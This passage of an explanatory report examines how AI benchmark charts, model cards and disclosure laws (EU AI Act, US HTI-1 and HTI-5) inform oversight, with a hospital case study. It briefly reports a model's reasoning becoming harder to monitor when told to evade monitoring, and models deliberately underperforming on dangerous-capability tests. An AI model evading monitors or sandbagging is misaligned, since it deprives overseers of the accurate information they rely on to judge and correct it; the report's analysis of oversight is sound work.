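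A chart can mislead when it combines scores from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like score for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

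OpenAI mentions the different harness only in a footnote to its table, which lists two changed settings. The company knew how much these settings could matter, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Technology journalists at TNW printed the 99.9% beside the 7.8% without explaining the difference, so a busy executive will probably miss it too.

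A summary can state its assumptions beside the number, for example "62.7% with the same software for every model, 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features". For the time horizon, it can show all three estimates. But the extra tests cost money. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, and the 12 results in its table cost about $360,000 in total. More numbers also give readers more to consider, and some will pick whichever number supports what they already wanted to do.

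### Badly drawn charts

In its livestream introducing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart comparing models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real-world coding. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that a bar for 52.8% was taller than both. The 69.1% was the score of o3, an older OpenAI model, while GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Viewers who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 was far ahead of o3, when the real difference was about six points.

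A second chart showed how often the models were deceptive in coding tasks. The printed figures were 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall as GPT-5's. This time GPT-5's printed figure was wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later gave the rate as 16.5%, which fits the original bars. Viewers who noticed the contradictions had no way to know that the numbers were right in the first chart and the bars were right in the second.

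OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the chart errors on tired staff who had been working late. He also said that the accompanying blog post and system card were accurate, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. A link from each chart to its source would therefore have helped a sceptical viewer. Adding a link takes the developer almost no effort, but readers have to spend time finding the figure, especially if the link leads to the first page of a 200-page report. A link also doesn't help people who see a copied chart in someone else's slides. PC Gamer found the original video still online after OpenAI had published corrected charts.

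The corrected coding chart still needed a footnote. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that the company used only the 477 of the test's 500 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, 0.4 points less than GPT-5. Depending on the other 23 tasks, GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been from about 71% to 76%, so the chart couldn't establish which model was ahead. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had dropped inconvenient tasks, but nothing in these reports proves it.

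Checking whether bars match their labels takes little effort, and software can do it, but the software may need explicit instructions. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda (2026) had an AI agent rate ten flawed charts without telling it about the flaws, and the agent rated several of them highly readable. This was a small test with one agent and no human readers, but it is a reason to ask a reviewer directly about axes and proportions as well as whether a chart is clear.

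### Results that the developer chooses

An accurate chart can still mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and the difference between their scores varies by chance, with a standard deviation of three points. If one developer charts only the five tests on which its model did best against the other, that model will appear ahead on all five, by about 3.6 points on average.

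OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed record scores in mathematics, coding and health, among other areas. It did not list the model's results on two older sets of ARC puzzles. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5 scored lower than a competitor, Grok 4, on both sets, with 65.7% against 66.7% on one and 9.9% against 16% on the other.

A one-page card made from the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra would leave out the less flattering results, which appear further down. The opening paragraphs mention scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three tests. The table near the end shows that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On a combined index by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored less than half a point above its predecessor and 4.5 points below Fable 5.1.

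The table also has gaps. OpenAI writes that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. For a legislator interested in oversight, this may be the most important result on the page, but it has no row in the table. The alignment section has six rows, and Astra does better than its predecessor in all five that include both. Of the 24 spaces for competitors' results in that section, 21 are blank. The blanks may have an ordinary explanation, since most of the tests are OpenAI's own, but a test run only on OpenAI's models can't show whether Astra is safer than its competitors.

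Developers can also choose between several results of the same test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing them. According to TNW's summary of the findings, Astra's rate of false claims on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The changes mostly favoured Astra, though two of Anthropic's scores went up. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, setup and run.

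Two Stanford researchers found that the system card didn't say how many items the test had, so readers can't tell whether chance explains the change from 4.2% to 2%. With 200 items, the confidence interval around 4.2% would run from about 1.4% to 7%, and a second result of 2% could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, it would run from about 3.6% to 4.8%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI suggested that developers say what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would take little effort.

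A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the results and prepare the summary. An independent editor can add a competitor's better score from public sources, but usually needs the developer's cooperation to learn anything that isn't public. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Independent preparation also takes time and money, and an outsider's name on the summary might make readers less watchful. In the bacteria experiment, certification had that effect on people before they had used the system.

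### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

A visual summary can mislead even if an independent editor prepares it with access to every published result, because the tests themselves may be flawed. Eriksson and colleagues found that many critics question the tests' construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In one of their examples, a model seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition and which were visible in most of the training images of collapsed lungs. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A chart that accurately showed the model's original high score would have misled a hospital, which needs such a tool most for patients who have not yet been treated.

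A score can also mislead if the model saw the test questions during training. When researchers gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website in 2023, it regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. OpenAI had a similar concern when it tested Astra's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but only 39% on a new one built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a security officer would plan differently if she saw the 39% rather than the 100%.

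Safety tests can be just as hard to interpret. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability, so a rising "safety" bar may only mean that the model has become more capable. In another study, researchers instructed leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless tests. A short bar on a chart of dangerous abilities is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to find out what the model could do.

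The review can't show how common these faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected criticism of benchmarks, and only from 2014 to 2024. Some newer tests may avoid these faults. Improving existing tests would not, however, fill gaps in what they cover. The review describes researchers who compared medical practitioners' needs with the available clinical benchmarks and found none for the tasks that practitioners most urgently wanted AI to do. A chart of existing results would not show a hospital committee that these benchmarks are missing.

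A summary could describe what the model had to do instead of just naming the test. A committee would learn much more from "finds collapsed lungs, mostly in patients who already have a chest drain" than from a percentage. But someone with medical training would have to look through the test X-rays to write that description.

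## What do laws require decision-makers to be shown, and what else does oversight need?

Developers choose most of what goes into model documentation, but laws can require some of it. From December 2027, the European Union (EU) will require developers of many high-risk AI systems to give buyers a set list of facts in a form they can understand. The United States is abolishing a similar rule for hospital software. Even a committee that receives and understands all the facts may be unable to act on them because it lacks the authority, staff or technical means to restrict the model.

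### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The vendor of a tool that detects bleeding in head scans is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* calls for information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear" and is relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

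| The instructions must cover | Condition in the text |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose | None |
| Tested accuracy, with the measures used, and known circumstances that could change it | None |
| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | None |
| Performance for particular groups of people | "When appropriate" |
| Input data, or the data used for training and testing | "When appropriate" |
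| Changes to the system that the provider has already planned | If there are any |
| Measures for human oversight, including aids for interpreting the output | None |
| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None |
| How to collect and interpret the system's logs | "Where relevant" |

The article doesn't require a visual format. The instructions can come "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise", so a provider could comply with ten pages of plain text or with a one-page label that links to a longer document. Providers may find it hard to be both concise and complete, and the article sets no page limit and no test of whether a document is comprehensible. It also doesn't specify who at the hospital has to understand the instructions, so a provider could reasonably write them for radiologists, even if the finance director on the same committee can't follow them.

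Two of the conditions matter a great deal for oversight. A provider has to report accuracy but can choose the measure, so a hospital might receive an AUC when it needs the number of missed bleeds. The provider also has to give results for separate groups, but only "when appropriate". Because the provider writes the instructions, it decides when that is, and a hospital could disagree.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

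- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for instance with a stop button

A visual summary could help with the first three. For the other two, people need controls in the software and permission to use them. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use. Lohachab and colleagues quote this duty as one reason for their structured model card. If the instructions don't give an error rate for a group of patients, a hospital has no figure to compare its own results with.

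None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 2026 that simplified the Act, postponed them but left the wording of Article 13 as it was. The new dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*:

| Kind of high-risk system | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, among them decisions about public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
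| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, among them medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The head of a benefits agency would probably get her instructions in 2027. The hospital committee may not get its instructions until August 2028, and would get them then only if its tool is a medical device that needs an assessment by an outside body. A separate chapter of the Act sets different duties for general-purpose models, such as the one the legislator is reading about.

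### The American rule and its removal

The US rule covered a much narrower field, the software that hospitals use for patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects how much they are paid. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, the agency wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of basic information about the software's predictive algorithms so that they could judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and appropriate.

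From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they offered, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks and limits, training data, performance, validation process, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. The comparison fits the contents better than the presentation, since many food labels also print a recommended daily amount to help shoppers judge whether a figure is high. A committee member who reads that a sepsis model has an AUC of 0.76 has no similar reference point.

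In December 2025, the agency proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" these requirements, which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls the AI "model card" requirements. After receiving more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole, it removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria rather than the planned 34, but it still removed the model card requirements. It also removed the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

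ONC's main argument was that the information wasn't being used. According to the National Law Review, developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with it. The law firm Reed Smith summarised the case for the proposal as being that the information hadn't been shown to be clinically useful and that White House policy was to deregulate AI. ONC also wanted to reduce developers' expenses and support innovation, according to its *HTI-5 Final Rule*. The government expects the whole rule to save over $1.5 billion, but that figure covers many other requirements, so the cost of the model cards can't be worked out from it.

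The American Hospital Association, by contrast, asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). In its own analysis, ONC assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than pass them on through lower prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

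The argument from low use is weaker than it sounds. The reports came from developers, who had to pay for the disclosures, and were about clinicians, who may have a few minutes per patient and little reason to look up how someone trained a model. A purchasing committee might open the page once, find that the developer had never tested the tool on children, and reject the tool. Counting how many clinicians open the page would miss this. But the hospitals' objection is about who should do the work, and it doesn't show that they did anything useful with the 31 items while they had them.

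The hospitals' point about duplicated work is the stronger one. If 300 hospitals want to know which patients a developer excluded from its tests, one public answer saves 299 enquiries. Without a public answer, large hospitals can probably get answers by refusing to sign a contract until the developer provides them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

Some obligations remain under contracts with customers, anti-discrimination laws and, for some tools, Food and Drug Administration rules. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6. Meanwhile, a hospital that wants the 31 items can write them into its contract, much as Brooks and colleagues wanted their own policy card written into federal agencies' contracts.

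### Why readable information may not lead to action

Laws like these mostly deal with the supply of information. Gaube and colleagues break oversight down into three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available, that overseers notice it, and that they interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers are able to act, which depends on their authority, skills, willingness and coordination with others, and that a feasible action exists to deal with the risk.

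A good visual summary mainly helps overseers notice and interpret problems, so the organisation has to arrange whatever else oversight needs. Gaube and colleagues designed a template for this, in which an organisation describes the technology that supports its overseers, such as dashboards and alarms, and records each overseer's competence, authority and responsibilities. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the organisation had formally appointed two overseers, and filling in the template revealed a risk that each would leave the job to the other, which even an excellent dashboard would not have fixed.

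Incentives can also work against oversight. Staff who have to meet a productivity target may do better by accepting a model's output quickly than by questioning it. In the worst case, an organisation makes someone responsible for a model's errors without giving them the power to prevent them. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, and that the overseer can become a scapegoat when something goes wrong. A model card could make this worse, because after a missed bleed, a hospital could say that the card listed the weakness and the radiologist should have known about it.

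In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what overseers themselves want. They ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. In the first session, the researchers told participants that university regulations required a human overseer, and gave them 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each.

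Participants often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they used their knowledge of the model's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or when they focused on borderline grades. Some also liked to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That may help people stay motivated, but the model's mistakes could just as well be in the tests they skipped.

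From the discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of the overseer's role, responsibilities and tasks
- insight into what the model can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other overseers and with the AI

Model documentation mainly serves the second need. In the other session, each group drew its ideal screen on paper, and the researchers drew 12 recommendations from these designs and from research on job design. They did not measure whether such a screen would help people catch more errors. The workshops also focused on checking single outputs, whereas a committee usually deals with a model's overall results. Committee members would still benefit from a clear role, because each may assume that someone else has read the section on limitations.

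One aim of the recommendations is to keep overseers engaged, which matters because people are poor at watching for rare errors over long periods. A screen that gives them something to work out may hold their attention better than one they only look at. In Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment, questions from the AI improved reliance, though the groups were small.

### A weak result for one group of patients

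Suppose a hospital committee receives a clear one-page card for its bleeding detector. The tool found 184 of 200 bleeds (92%) in the vendor's test. A bar chart shows that it found 163 of 170 (96%) in patients without previous head surgery and 21 of 30 (70%) in patients with it. The second bar is red, and everyone notices it.

They first need to know whether the difference is real. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 86%, so even the top of it is well below 96%. Someone on the committee has to be able to work this out, or the card has to include it.

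The committee then needs to know how many such patients the hospital has, which no vendor can tell it. Suppose the hospital scans 480 of them a year and 48 have a bleed. If the tool detects 70% of these bleeds, it would miss about 14, compared with two at its detection rate for other patients. Radiologists read every scan, but the tool moves the ones it flags to the front of the queue, so a patient whose bleed it misses waits longer for treatment.

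The obvious decision is to restrict the tool to patients without previous head surgery. The card has done its job by this point, but several questions remain:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can the committee restrict a tool, or only approve its purchase? | It has to persuade the medical director |
| Does the contract let the hospital restrict the tool? | It has to negotiate with the vendor |
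| Can the software tell who has had head surgery? | Someone has to check each patient's record before the scan |
| Is someone responsible for that check at night and at weekends? | The restriction applies only during office hours |
| Can a radiologist read these scans first? | The patients wait in the ordinary queue, as they would with a missed bleed |

The plan could easily fail on the third question, because the tool analyses images, while the history of surgery is in the patient's record, and the two systems may not be connected. A simple solution would be for the radiographer, who operates the scanner, to ask patients about head surgery and mark the scan as urgent if they have had it. This would affect 480 scans a year, or about nine a week. It would add little work for radiologists, who would read the same scans in a different order.

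The committee also has to decide when to reconsider. If it switches the tool off for these patients, it won't find out whether an update has fixed the problem. It could instead let the tool analyse their scans without showing anyone the results, and later compare those results with the radiologists' diagnoses. With 48 bleeds a year, or about four a month, a single miss would change the monthly detection rate by about 25 percentage points, so a dashboard that turned red or green every month would mostly reflect chance. After a year, the margin of uncertainty would still be about 13 points either way, but that is small enough to detect a large improvement.

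Noticing a problem and being able to act on it multiply each other. Imagine that 20 hospitals buy the same tool. With the old technical report, eight committees notice the weak result, and with the new card, 16 do. If noticing has nothing to do with being able to act, this is how many would restrict the tool:

| | Old report: 8 notice | New card: 16 notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 can act | 2 | 4 |
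| 15 of 20 can act | 6 | 12 |

An experiment on comprehension would show that the card doubled the share of committees that saw the problem, from 40% to 80%. But where few committees can act, the share that restrict the tool rises only from 10% to 20%. Giving more committees the authority and the means to act would raise that share more than the card does, even if they kept the old report. The card becomes much more valuable once committees have both the authority and the means.

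### What organisations have done with the information

The US rule gave hospitals almost two years with standard information about predictive tools, long enough to see what organisations do with it. Developers reported that most clinicians ignored it. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, claims that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards for AI tools they had built themselves, but it gives no source. A hospital that builds its own tool is in effect the developer, so it had to produce the 31 items too. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that hospitals changed their paperwork, and they may have gone on approving the same tools.

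Hospitals seem to have reason to be selective. Lohachab and colleagues cite a survey of 43 US health systems in which only 38% of those that had adopted AI to identify high-risk patients reported a high degree of success. They take this as a sign that hospitals need better ways to assess the evidence before committing to a tool. But tools can disappoint for many reasons, including poor training and late alerts, so we can't tell from the survey how many of these purchases a better card would have prevented.

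None of these observations includes a count of the questions a committee asked, the conditions it imposed or the tools it withdrew. Hospitals could collect these counts from committee minutes. As with reliance, a higher count would be an improvement only if the committee restricted the right tools.

From 28 December 2026, researchers could compare hospitals that keep the 31 items in their contracts with hospitals that don't. But the hospitals that insist on the information are probably more careful anyway, and would restrict more tools even without it. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying the same hospitals before and after the change, to see whether those that lost the information began to miss weaknesses they would previously have caught.
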